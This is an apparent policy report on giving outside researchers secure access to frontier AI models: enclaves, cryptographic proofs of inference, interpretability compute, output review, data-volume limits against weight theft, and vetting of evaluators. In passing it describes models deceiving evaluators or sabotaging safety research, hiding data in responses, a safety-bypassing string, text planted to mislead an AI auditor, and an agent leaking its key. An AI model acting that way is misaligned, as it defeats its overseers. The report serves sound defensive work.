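FlashProve is fast by the standards of the field. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing systems needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. FlashProve proved a batch of 24 requests on a far larger model in under four minutes, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

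Proving a reply takes 72 times the normal GPU time, so no company would prove every one. But proving one in a thousand, chosen at random after the replies had gone out, would add only about 7% to GPU time and would eventually catch a provider that often substituted a cheaper model. Razzaq also reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which is far too low for much of the work AI agents do.

Another problem is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers and round differently. Song points out that the two versions can diverge over a long text or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. When they do, an honest provider can't prove its reply.

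Song's own system checks random samples of the calculation the service really performed. It needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Its default settings let a provider skip almost half the computation without being caught. Stricter settings catch smaller cheats but require more computation.

Anthropic also warns that FlashProve's paper, formally proven protocol and working code may not match exactly. Even a perfect proof would show only which weights produced an answer, not whether the model was lying.

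### Twenty-eight minutes of agreement for one minute of work

Agreeing on a program and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds in the 2024 pilot, with everyone on the same call. Sending the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At that rate, if a researcher changed her code ten times a day, approvals would take about four and a half hours, and both organisations would need someone available throughout. Approval would probably take longer for a complicated program that put real secrets at risk.

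A fixed program is an advantage for a planned test because everyone knows what ran, and an auditor can repeat the test on the next model without another argument over the method. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

A fixed program is poorly suited to exploratory research, just as the fixed software in RAND's proposed data centres would be. The two sides could approve a set of tools in advance, such as Pour Demain's four measurements, but a researcher couldn't add a fifth without asking. If they instead approved a system that runs any code she likes, the developer would learn very little from attestation about what she had done, and the security of the weights would depend on the checks on what she took out.

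*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests putting an open-source language model inside the TEE as the auditor. The model could read a company's private records and report only on an agreed question. It could follow an unexpected lead without showing the records to anyone, but both sides would have to trust its judgement, and a company could plant text in the records to mislead it.

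For now, exploratory work probably belongs in the guarded room. Once a researcher knows exactly what she wants to test, she can finalize the program, and other auditors can run it in sealed hardware on each new model.

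## What research an enclave must support: computing power and tools

Researchers in an enclave can follow up an unexpected result immediately only if the enclave has the hardware and software for the next experiment. Some white-box methods need little more than a running copy of the model, while others need more than a hundred GPUs or storage thousands of times the size of the model.

### The main methods

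| Method | What the researcher does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Records the numbers the model computes at chosen layers | A running model and storage |
| Training probes | Trains a small program to guess something from the activations, such as whether the model is lying | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | Trains a second network to split activations into separate features, many of which match ideas people recognise | Activations from billions of tokens |
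| Steering | Changes activations while the model runs and watches how its behaviour changes | A way to write to the activations |
| Gradient-based attacks | Calculates which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer | More memory than ordinary use |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears | A separate copy of the weights and by far the most memory |
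| Comparing checkpoints | Runs the same test on copies saved during training to find when a behaviour appeared | Several versions of the model |

Researchers often combine reading and writing activations, as in activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the city.

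According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a full search requires running the model once for each component tested. For a model with 100 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens, testing every layer at every position would take 5,000 runs. A faster approximation can identify promising places to test exactly.

A newer method uses one language model to explain another. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer ordinary questions about a second model's activations. In one test, the second model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to find the word.

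Researchers can use all these methods on open models, but the results may not apply to closed ones. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted concepts into Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an independent researcher's attempt to repeat the experiment on one of the largest open models, which detected and correctly named the concept in none of 400 trials.

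The researcher suspected that Anthropic's training explained the difference but couldn't rule out other causes. They had used different software, tested only two concepts, and rounded the weights to 8 bits because the full-precision model was too expensive to run. In an enclave with Claude, they could have run the same code on both models.

### How much memory and storage

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, 100 layers and a width of 16,384, meaning each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token.

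- Loading the model: at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the weights take 1 terabyte (TB). NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the weights, with 128 gigabytes left for the calculations.
- Saving activations: a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so one layer produces 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token. Multiplied by 100 layers, that is about 3.3 megabytes. A billion tokens would take 3.3 petabytes, or 3,300 TB.
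- Full fine-tuning: a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight. The weight itself takes two, its gradient two, a more precise copy four, and two running averages that guide the next adjustment eight. A trillion weights therefore take 16 TB. Since 16,000 ÷ 141 is about 113.5, this needs at least 114 GPUs, and the activations take more memory on top.

Fine-tuning takes less memory if a researcher freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, because most of the memory is then used to hold the 1 TB model. But if this method fails to bring out a hidden ability, that may be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure with full fine-tuning would be.

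Researchers also rarely save every layer. One layer of the illustrative model would take up about 33 TB per billion tokens. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire, the company now examining OpenAI's models, describes saving one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The data took up about 33 TB after compression. Each machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year.

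Goodfire needed that much data to train a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder can also be large. One that sorted the illustrative model's activations into a million features would have about 33 billion weights.

Probes need far less storage. In their lie-detection tests, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over each reply. For 3,000 conversations with the illustrative model, this averaging would produce only about 98 megabytes per layer. Running finished probes is also quick. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces the open-source tool that Pour Demain used in its sealed-hardware trial, reports a test of three lie detectors on 371 samples. The test took under four and a half minutes with a trillion-weight model on 16 GPUs.

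An enclave could therefore start with one or two machines for probes and steering, and rent time on a larger cluster when someone needs full fine-tuning. But the cluster would hold a complete copy of the weights, so it would need the same protection as the room.

### One shared copy of a large model

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists providing computing power to outsiders as an open problem. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, is an attempt to solve it for open models. Researchers elsewhere send it experiments to run on large models that it keeps loaded.

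*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of AI models to show why this was needed. About 61% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a common multiple-choice test, on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available, but they were expensive and difficult to run.

An NDIF experiment has four steps:

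1. The researcher writes code with NNsight, a free software library, to say what she wants to read or change. She might set three of a model's internal numbers to 10 while it completes "The truth is the".
2. NNsight converts her code into a graph, a record of the operations and where each one connects to the model. It sends this to NDIF.
3. NDIF's server carries out her operations between the model's own steps.
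4. She gets back only the values she asked to save. In this example, the change can make the model answer "lie" where it would have answered "truth".

Everyone shares one loaded copy of the model. A researcher's changes apply only to her own request, so the next person gets the original. Sharing also saves time, because nobody has to load the model first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in tests that, for models with 3 billion or more weights, activation patching ran faster through NDIF than on a dedicated server.

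NSF, the US science funding agency, announced a $9 million grant for the project. About $6.2 million of this had been committed, according to HigherGov's grant data page, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*. The full cost is probably higher, because the GPUs belong to a university supercomputer that NSF also supports. Researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use NDIF for free, according to its page *The Fabric*.

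NDIF counts 32 papers that used its service. Its team has highlighted several studies, including one on an image generator's internal features and another on how language models handle words split into several tokens. Some of this research might have happened anyway, since NDIF also hosts models small enough for a single GPU. The clearest gain is access to Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says the service can also load other models on demand, including checkpoints.

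A German-led team built a European copy, which 16 researchers tried for six weeks in 2025. Use grew to more than 700 requests in a day, but users had trouble with slow downloads of activations and interrupted runs (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). An enclave would avoid the slow downloads because researchers would analyse the activations on site.

NDIF hosts only open models. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), its head, David Bau, proposes a similar service for closed models, with a neutral host and a limit on outgoing data so low that copying the weights would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years. For example, if all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, copying 1 TB would take 200 days. The limit would give the host time to notice a theft, but it would also force researchers to do most of their analysis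 on the host's computers.

### Why private serving code gets in the way

NDIF's engineers can read the code of the models they host. A closed developer answers customers with private serving code, which its engineers have built for speed. Goodfire had to deal with similar optimisations in SGLang, a public serving program:

- SGLang mixes tokens from many requests, so Goodfire had to work out which activations belonged to which text.
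- It splits long prompts into pieces, so the activations for one document arrive separately.
- It spreads each layer over several GPUs, and each may hold only part of a result.
- It can replay recorded sequences of GPU operations, which makes it hard to insert research code.

Goodfire read the activations at a point where the GPUs had already combined their results, and did not use the recordings. It could do this because SGLang's code is public. A researcher visiting a closed developer would need to see the private code or ask the company's engineers to change it. The code would probably reveal the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR by default.

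The developer could instead load the weights into a simple research program, but experiments would take much longer. *vLLM-Lens* estimates that a widely used research library is about ten times slower than vLLM, another public serving program. The simple program might also round numbers differently from the public service, so researchers would have to check that both gave similar answers.

Another option is to let visitors use the developer's internal research tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, a 2021 Anthropic system that let the company's researchers run any code on a remotely hosted model. Each researcher needed a separate copy of the model because one person's code could interfere with another's. With the illustrative model, five visitors would need at least 40 GPUs. This option is expensive but probably the best choice for a small enclave, because the developer's staff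 already know how to maintain the tools.

Developers could also add a research plug-in to their serving code. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes one for vLLM that reads or changes activations at layers the user names in a settings file. The vLLM-Lens plug-in does similar work and slowed vLLM by only about 20% in a test that read one layer. But it currently works only on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, so a researcher studying smaller components would have to extend it.

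### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors with less access to a model could make up for it with more data or computing power. Computing power here means the size of the detector an auditor trains and excludes the GPUs that run the model. They varied all three and looked for combinations that gave the same score, which would show that an auditor could trade one resource for another.

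| Task | More access | More data | A larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | Helped little | Helped a lot | Helped a lot with enough data |
| Detecting when a developer swaps in the answer to another question | Essential | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting a language model's lies | One layer helped a lot, and further layers usually added little | Helped most without internals | Helped slightly |

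In the test of swapped answers, the detector did no better than chance when it saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, regardless of its size or the amount of data. It did better when it also saw the model's confidence and internal layers. This makes sense because a dishonest developer can easily change an answer but would have more trouble faking all the activations that led to it. The models in this test were tiny classifiers, though, with only five inputs.

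The lie detectors worked best with both access and data, scoring a near-perfect 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 conversations. But how much access helped depended on the model. Detectors that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Scores on Mistral's model also kept improving with deeper layers. A regulator who based the required access on tests of Gemma would have set it too low for Mistral's model.

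More training data sometimes made the detectors worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lies. Detectors with access to the model's internals began to score lower on these lies after about 560 training conversations, possibly because they had learned details specific to those conversations.

These results suggest that one layer could be enough for visitors running a planned lie-detection test, which would cut storage a hundredfold in the illustrative model. But a researcher who is still trying to find where a behaviour comes from doesn't know which layer to ask for. In activation patching, she normally searches through all of them.

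### Software, coding assistants and upkeep

Research code usually depends on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. One package can depend on dozens more. An enclave without internet access would need its own collection of checked packages and someone to review additions. Staff could load common packages before a visit and test unfamiliar ones on an isolated machine. Reviewers should record the exact version of each package they approve, because a later update could contain malicious code.

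NNsight's graphs could reduce the number of programs that need review. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, researchers build experiments from 217 basic operations. A host could approve these operations once and then accept many new experiments without installing anything. However, the vLLM-Lens developers found such graphs hard to debug, and someone could still combine permitted operations to copy sensitive data into the results.

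Software that works elsewhere may also fail at a restricted site. Heithoff and colleagues tried to move their system to a university cluster where they had no administrator rights. They had to rebuild much of the setup with different software, and left out the monitoring screens for lack of time. An enclave should therefore test its tools on its own machines before visitors arrive.

Researchers will also want AI coding assistants. An ordinary online assistant would send their code and results to an outside company, possibly a rival of the developer, so they would need one that runs inside the enclave. If that assistant is a large open model, it might need almost as much hardware as the model under study. In the vLLM-Lens tests, GLM-5, with 745 billion weights, ran on 20 GPUs.

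It would be unwise to use the developer's own model as the assistant, because it would be writing the code for experiments on itself, and the METR reviewers were concerned about models sabotaging safety research. A different model would be safer, though researchers would still have to check its code. The developers of vLLM-Lens found that coding agents could add new measurements fairly easily but struggled to understand how vLLM worked. Newer agents may do better, but an outside model won't have seen the developer's private code.

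Somebody also has to repair machines and adapt the tools to each new model. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough experienced staff to support deeper outside access, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. The developer's engineers would probably need to maintain the model's software, since they know the private code. The enclave's own staff could maintain the researchers' computers, packages and backups, which would make it harder for a developer to erase visitors' work by accident, as OpenAI did during the newspapers' lawsuit.

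### What each setting allows

Casper and colleagues match audit methods to levels of access. In their view, auditors could attack a model, fine-tune it and study its internals through an interface that lets them run any procedure on it without copying the weights. In practice, auditors can do less, because the host has to provide the hardware, accept the software and check what leaves the enclave.

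| Research | Public prompt access | Remote interface like NDIF | Sealed hardware | Guarded room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and manual attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading activations and training probes | No | Yes | With an approved program | Yes |
| Training sparse autoencoders | No | If the host provides storage and training | With an approved program and enough storage | With enough storage |
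| Steering and activation patching | No | Yes | With an approved program | Yes |
| Gradient-based attacks | No | Yes | With an approved program | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning of the illustrative model | No | With a separate copy and at least 114 GPUs | With an approved program and at least 114 sealed GPUs | With a separate copy and at least 114 GPUs |
| Comparing internals across checkpoints | No | If the host loads them | If the developer supplies them | If the developer supplies them |
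| Writing a new tool during the project | Only for prompts and answers | Within the permitted operations | After another approval | If the software rules allow it |

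## Checking what researchers take out

Somebody has to check whatever a researcher wants to take out of the enclave before it leaves, whether it is written findings, a chart or a lie detector she trained. Statistical offices have decades of practice at this, but many of their rules depend on how many people or firms a figure is based on, and that number is a poor guide to whether an output gives away a model.

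### What can leak, and how

A statistical office protects individual records, so its checkers worry about any single number that could expose one brewery. A single weight from a model exposes nothing. A thief needs a large share of them, and a rule that requires ten firms behind every figure can't detect that. The developer also has other secrets, which get out in different ways:

- Weights leak in bulk, in one large file or in many small ones that add up.
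- Training methods leak in words. A sentence about the examples a company used in the last stage of training could save a rival months of experiments.
- Dangerous capabilities leak through examples. If a transcript contains working instructions for a poison, publishing it endangers people who have nothing to do with the developer.
- Commercial plans leak through context. A test score for an unreleased model tells rivals how good the next product will be.

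Methods can be worth stealing even without the model. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the computer systems that train the company's models.

Secure data centres met part of this problem when researchers began training models on confidential records, such as patients' files, and wanted to take the models out. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the centres had no mature way to check them. Their staff had learned to read tables and graphs, but people can't read a trained model, so a checker who sees nothing wrong in one still doesn't know whether it is safe. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no agreed level of acceptable risk for letting a model leave.

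Some centres can now test a trained model by running simulated attacks on it. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that does this, for example to find out whose records the model was trained on. An AI enclave could use the same approach but would need different attacks, because its reviewers want to know how much of the developer's model someone could rebuild from an output.

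A failed attack is weak evidence that an output is safe, though. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the attack may have been too feeble to find anything, and they want testers to try their methods first on cases where they know the answer. An enclave's staff could occasionally hide a piece of the real weights in a harmless-looking file and see whether the reviewers catch it.

### From one sentence to 65 gigabytes

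The illustrative model in the previous section had 100 layers and produced 16,384 numbers per token at each layer. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes.

- A simple probe needs one number for each of the 16,384 activations, so it takes 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or about 32 KB.
- An autoencoder with a million features needs 16,384 numbers to recognise each feature and another 16,384 to write it back. That makes 2 × 16,384 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes, or about 65 GB.
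- A small fine-tuning add-on might attach 2 × 16 × 16,384 numbers at four points in each layer. Over 100 layers, this comes to about 420 MB.

A reviewer reading one number per second would need four and a half hours to read the probe and about a thousand years to read the autoencoder.

Reading the probe wouldn't help much either, because one token's activations at one layer are also a list of 16,384 numbers, and the two lists could look alike. A better check is to rerun the researcher's code on the same data and see whether it produces the same probe. That takes minutes for a probe, but for an autoencoder it could mean repeating a training run on billions of tokens.

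Even an honestly trained autoencoder shows in detail how the model organises information, and it is unclear how much this would help someone copy the model. The safest default is to leave the autoencoder in the enclave, where the researcher who trained it and later visitors can use it. The researcher loses little, because the autoencoder is useless without the model's activations.

| Output | What it could give away | Default rule |
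|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Training methods, plans, dangerous details | Release after two people have read it |
| Score | How good an unreleased model is | Release, rounded |
| Chart | The same, plus any data stored in the file | Release as a plain image |
| Transcripts | Dangerous instructions, or material for imitating the model | Release the few that the finding needs |
| Code | The model's architecture, or data hidden in the program | Release without the developer's own code |
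| Probe | A small part of how the model represents something | Keep inside unless she shows a need |
| Fine-tuning add-on | A way to remove the model's safeguards | Keep inside |
| Autoencoder | A detailed map of the model's internals | Keep inside |

A fully fine-tuned copy is a complete model, so it should never leave.

### What a volume limit can promise

Model weights are large and most findings are small, so limiting how quickly data can leave an enclave can slow the theft of weights without holding up most findings. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware that enforces such a limit, so that the limit still works if nobody notices the theft.

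*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A volume limit therefore gives a guarantee that no reviewer can, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding what is in the files.

If an enclave lets out at most 100 MB a day, removing one terabyte of model weights would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The limit has to cover all visitors together, because ten visitors with 100 MB a day each could remove the weights in under three years.

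The 27-year estimate also depends on the thief taking every weight at full precision. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could compress 16-bit weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, that would cut the time to between 100 days and 21 months.

A lower limit would restore the margin. The plain text of about a hundred books fits into 100 MB, and a researcher rarely writes that much in a day. At 1 MB a day, even the smallest compressed copy of the weights, about 10 GB, would take about 27 years to remove. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that text compresses far better than weights do, so an enclave could compress the findings before counting them against the limit and set the limit even lower.

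Exporting the 65 GB autoencoder at 100 MB a day would take almost two years, so its maker would ask for an exception. That one exception would be big enough to hide the 10 GB copy of the model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says its limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and that other controls are necessary where it isn't. It also suggests shrinking results inside the enclave before sending them out. For example, the researcher could publish descriptions of the 200 features that matter to her finding, which would fit in a short document.

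If the weights leak anyway, the developer will want to know where they came from. Brown and colleagues recommend adding a hidden mark to the weights. They found the mark cheap to add and fairly hard to remove. If the enclave's copy had its own mark, the developer could tell whether a stolen model came from the enclave.

### What the limit misses

A limit on data volume may not stop small secrets from leaving. A training secret can fit in one sentence, as can the key that decrypts the weights, which is typically 32 bytes long. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested ways to detect data hidden in a model's responses. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. Stealing a whole model at that rate would be impractically slow, but at 0.03 bits per token, leaking the key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or about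 13 pages of text.

Outputs that look harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. In 2024, researchers recovered the final layer of a commercial language model using only answers from its ordinary interface, none of which would have alarmed a reviewer by itself. An enclave therefore has to record everything it releases and judge each new output alongside the earlier ones, much as statistical checkers look for two tables that together expose one firm's data.

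Transcripts raise the same worry, because a rival can train a model on them. Brännvall and colleagues cite a developer's report of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. A volume limit does help here, because a research paper needs only a few dozen exchanges. If an average exchange takes 5 KB, a limit of 100 MB a day would let out 20,000 exchanges daily, and collecting 16 million would take more than two years.

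### A review procedure, and how it would cope

An enclave could combine the volume limit with a review like this:

1. The researcher states what kind of output she is submitting and what it is for. She removes anything the finding doesn't need.
2. Two reviewers check it separately. One works for the developer and the other for the enclave.
3. They have two working days for scores and charts, five for text, transcripts and code, and ten for a probe.
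4. A reviewer who objects must write down which passage is the problem, what kind of secret it reveals and how someone could use it. Embarrassment is not a valid reason.
5. The researcher can appeal to a neutral referee, who sees the uncut version and rules within five working days.
6. If anything stays out, the published report says so. It names the kind of information and explains whether the conclusion depends on it.

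If a reviewer misses a deadline, the case should go straight to the referee. Releasing the file automatically would be reckless because nobody can take it back, and refusing automatically would let the developer block the release by doing nothing.

The deadlines are ambitious compared with the Census Bureau's six weeks, though the Bureau's staff have to check whether results from many projects could be subtracted from one another to reveal confidential data. If ten researchers each submit two outputs a day, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every output, the enclave needs 20 hours of reviewing a day, or about three full-time people. It could save time by agreeing on the format of routine results in advance. A table with fixed columns and rounded numbers is quick to check and leaves little room to hide anything.

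Some findings would pass review easily. Suppose a researcher finds that a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, and she wants to publish two pages, a chart and 20 transcripts. None of this reveals how the company trained the model, so it should be out of the enclave within a week.

Checking a finding is harder when a researcher traces a model's behaviour to a particular step in training. If the developer's reviewer objects that the step is a trade secret, the referee has to find wording that protects the details and keeps the main finding, such as "The behaviour appeared after the company changed how it rewarded the model." But another developer who reads this sentence won't know which change to avoid, so the public loses useful information. The referee could let the researcher give the full account to a regulator or, if the developer agrees, to safety staff at other companies.

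A referee would have helped less with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. She might have restored some of it, and readers could have trusted that someone neutral had reviewed the removals. But if the measurements really were trade secrets, publishing them would have revealed those secrets.

The procedure would probably fail against a researcher who wants to smuggle out one sentence. She could hide it in her choice of words or remember it. Reviewers can make large thefts very difficult, but the enclave has to rely on admitting trustworthy researchers to protect small secrets.

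### Whose reviewers?

Statistical offices use their own staff to check what researchers take out, which works because the findings are about other organizations, such as breweries. An AI developer's reviewer would be judging findings about her own employer. She would also have reason to remove too much, since she could lose her job over a leaked secret but probably not over an unnecessary cut.

Brännvall and colleagues recommend that whoever tests an output should be sufficiently independent of the decision to release it. They also relay a warning that when companies help choose the tests in government-supervised trials of AI systems, the results can look good because of what the tests left out. An enclave run entirely by the developer's reviewers would have a similar weakness. The reviewers might have a plausible reason for everything they removed, and the published findings could still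 be much more favorable to the developer than the full set.

Independent reviewers may not know that an innocent-looking number reveals the size of an unannounced model, or that rivals worked out a supposed secret long ago. They also have to see the secrets to protect them, so each reviewer is another person who could leak them. Many people with the right expertise have worked for a competitor or hope to.

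Using one reviewer of each kind addresses most of these problems, as long as the developer doesn't choose the referee alone or pay her directly. Several developers could instead pay into a fund that covers her salary whatever she decides.

Developers will still hesitate to let an outsider overrule them about their most valuable secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer veto the release of files such as probes, add-ons and autoencoders, and let the referee make the final decision on text, scores and charts. The developer could then hold back files that might help someone copy the model. This would rarely suppress a finding, because the researcher could still describe what she had learned from the files.

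### Different versions for different readers

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but too important for only the developer and one researcher to know. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, deals with this by giving different readers different versions of an audit report:

| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| The company's board and relevant executives, and some regulators | The full report |
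| Other employees and relevant government bodies | A lightly redacted report |
| The public | A summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve |

The company could publish the summary itself, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. This goes further than a note that something is missing, because the auditor would be vouching that the summary doesn't mislead readers. If the two sides couldn't agree on what to remove, they would go to arbitration.

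The company can correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the preliminary conclusions. The auditors record its responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final report, so readers can see what the company disputed. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the missing information is unfavourable. An enclave could treat redactions the same way. If a company removed the evidence for a claim and the referee found its reasons inadequate, the report could say that readers should not give the company the benefit of the doubt.

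*Frontier AI Auditing* also defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how much an auditor could check. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them, at an estimated cost of roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence, for $1 million or more. At the third, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues didn't think the top two levels were feasible yet, but an enclave could let a regulator read the unredacted reports before the other requirements of those levels can be met.

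These rules suit audits better than research. An insurer may need only a trustworthy verdict on whether a company follows its safety policy, but a scientist who wants to build on a finding needs the method and enough data to repeat the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that other auditors be able to reproduce the key steps, but only if they have the unredacted report. For research, the enclave should keep the code and data and let another approved team repeat the work inside it.

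### Findings that should wait

Some findings should be delayed even if the researcher and the developer both want to publish. Suppose the researcher discovers a short string of characters that makes the model ignore its safety training. She wants credit, and the developer has already fixed its own model and wants to appear open. But the same string may work on other companies' models. The enclave's reviewer should be able to delay publication without the researcher's or developer's consent until those companies have had time to respond.

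The developer needs to hear about such a discovery quickly. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, along with legal protection for good-faith research. They rate evaluation results as a high risk for accidental exposure. Those results can include a list of a model's known weaknesses, and the list should stay in the enclave until the developer has fixed them.

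How long to delay publishing a flaw depends on whether anyone can fix it. For a flaw in a company's own service, the enclave could start with 30 working days, the longest delay that the EU's Code of Practice normally allows, and require the referee to approve any extension. Nobody can repair the copies of an openly published model that people have already downloaded, so the details of an attack on such a model may have to stay secret for much longer, and the enclave should never release working instructions for a weapon.

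Developers could abuse this rule by calling an embarrassing result hazardous. The referee should therefore consult a specialist in the relevant danger, such as a biologist, and ask who could be harmed and how. She can usually approve the conclusion and remove the details that would help someone cause harm. For example, the public can learn what it needs to know from "The model gave usable instructions in 3 of 50 attempts", which would be of little help to a criminal. If the attack is so simple that the announcement alone would send people looking for it, even that sentence should be held back for a few days while the developer blocks the attack.

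## Vetting the researchers

An enclave has to choose its visitors carefully because output checks can't stop a visitor from remembering a small secret. Vetting should establish whether an applicant is competent, will keep secrets, and is independent enough to publish a finding that hurts the developer.

Vetting researchers for competence and secrecy can favour those less likely to publish bad news. Suppose two people apply to study a company's model. One left the company last year, her old manager vouches for her, and she already knows the tools. The other is a professor who has criticised the company for years, knows nobody there and would need a month to learn the software. The former employee looks better on competence and secrecy, but the professor is probably more likely to publish bad news.

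Anthropic asks that evaluators be both expert and independent. They should understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Former employees often have the expertise, but some were paid partly in shares.

Personal contacts can also lead to useful work. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR reports that an Anthropic staff member initiated the collaboration. Anthropic might never have invited an equally skilled researcher whom its staff didn't know.

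### Code names and mock questioning

In February 2026 METR described how it protects the secrets that AI companies share with it. It checks each recruit's background and references, then trains them individually. The training includes mock questioning, in which recruits practise deflecting awkward questions.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels. An unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can prompt it or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

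The policy warns about leaks that an honest person might not notice. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. If someone readily says "we don't have access to that model" when that is true, her refusal to comment on another model gives away that they do have access to it. Staff should also be careful about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

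METR's computers run only approved programs, and most services accept logins only from approved devices. Software monitors the logs for signs of a stolen account or a malicious insider. METR also keeps a record of mistakes and near misses, which is useful only if people aren't afraid to report their own.

Under one of these rules, staff may comment on AI companies only from public information and should avoid sweeping judgements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. The rule makes sense because an insider's opinion can reveal what she has seen. But such secrecy can weaken independence, because it keeps some of the best-informed critics from saying everything they think.

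### A stolen key

METR (2026) also describes two security failures that year. In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in its login system left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its access key and used the key over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of computing credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice partly because the credits were free, so it received no bill and had no spending limit.

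A reference check would probably not have revealed the researcher's carelessness. METR's limits on access did more good than a check would have. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the key worked only on public models.

In May, hackers repeatedly probed METR's systems, possibly to gain access to frontier models. METR had accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive records. METR believes the hackers never reached those records. It paid a reward to the outside security researcher who found the flaw and has since hired a head of security.

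An enclave therefore needs to vet organisations as well as people. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues recommends a compulsory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins. Its other procedures include screening staff, approving access only for those who need it, reviewing patterns of queries, and working through a checklist when someone leaves. The contract should set an end date for access, require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report breaches, and forbid them from collecting the model's answers to train another model.

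These controls deal mainly with secrecy. An evaluator could follow all of them and still write whatever the developer wanted.

### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they assess. According to its description of its funding, METR refuses cash from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors and a small contract with the European AI Office, but accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. The March theft gives some idea of what this is worth, since one stolen key was used to spend $600,000 of credits in three weeks.

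Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge a market price for their work. Apollo refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's result, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of its evaluation.

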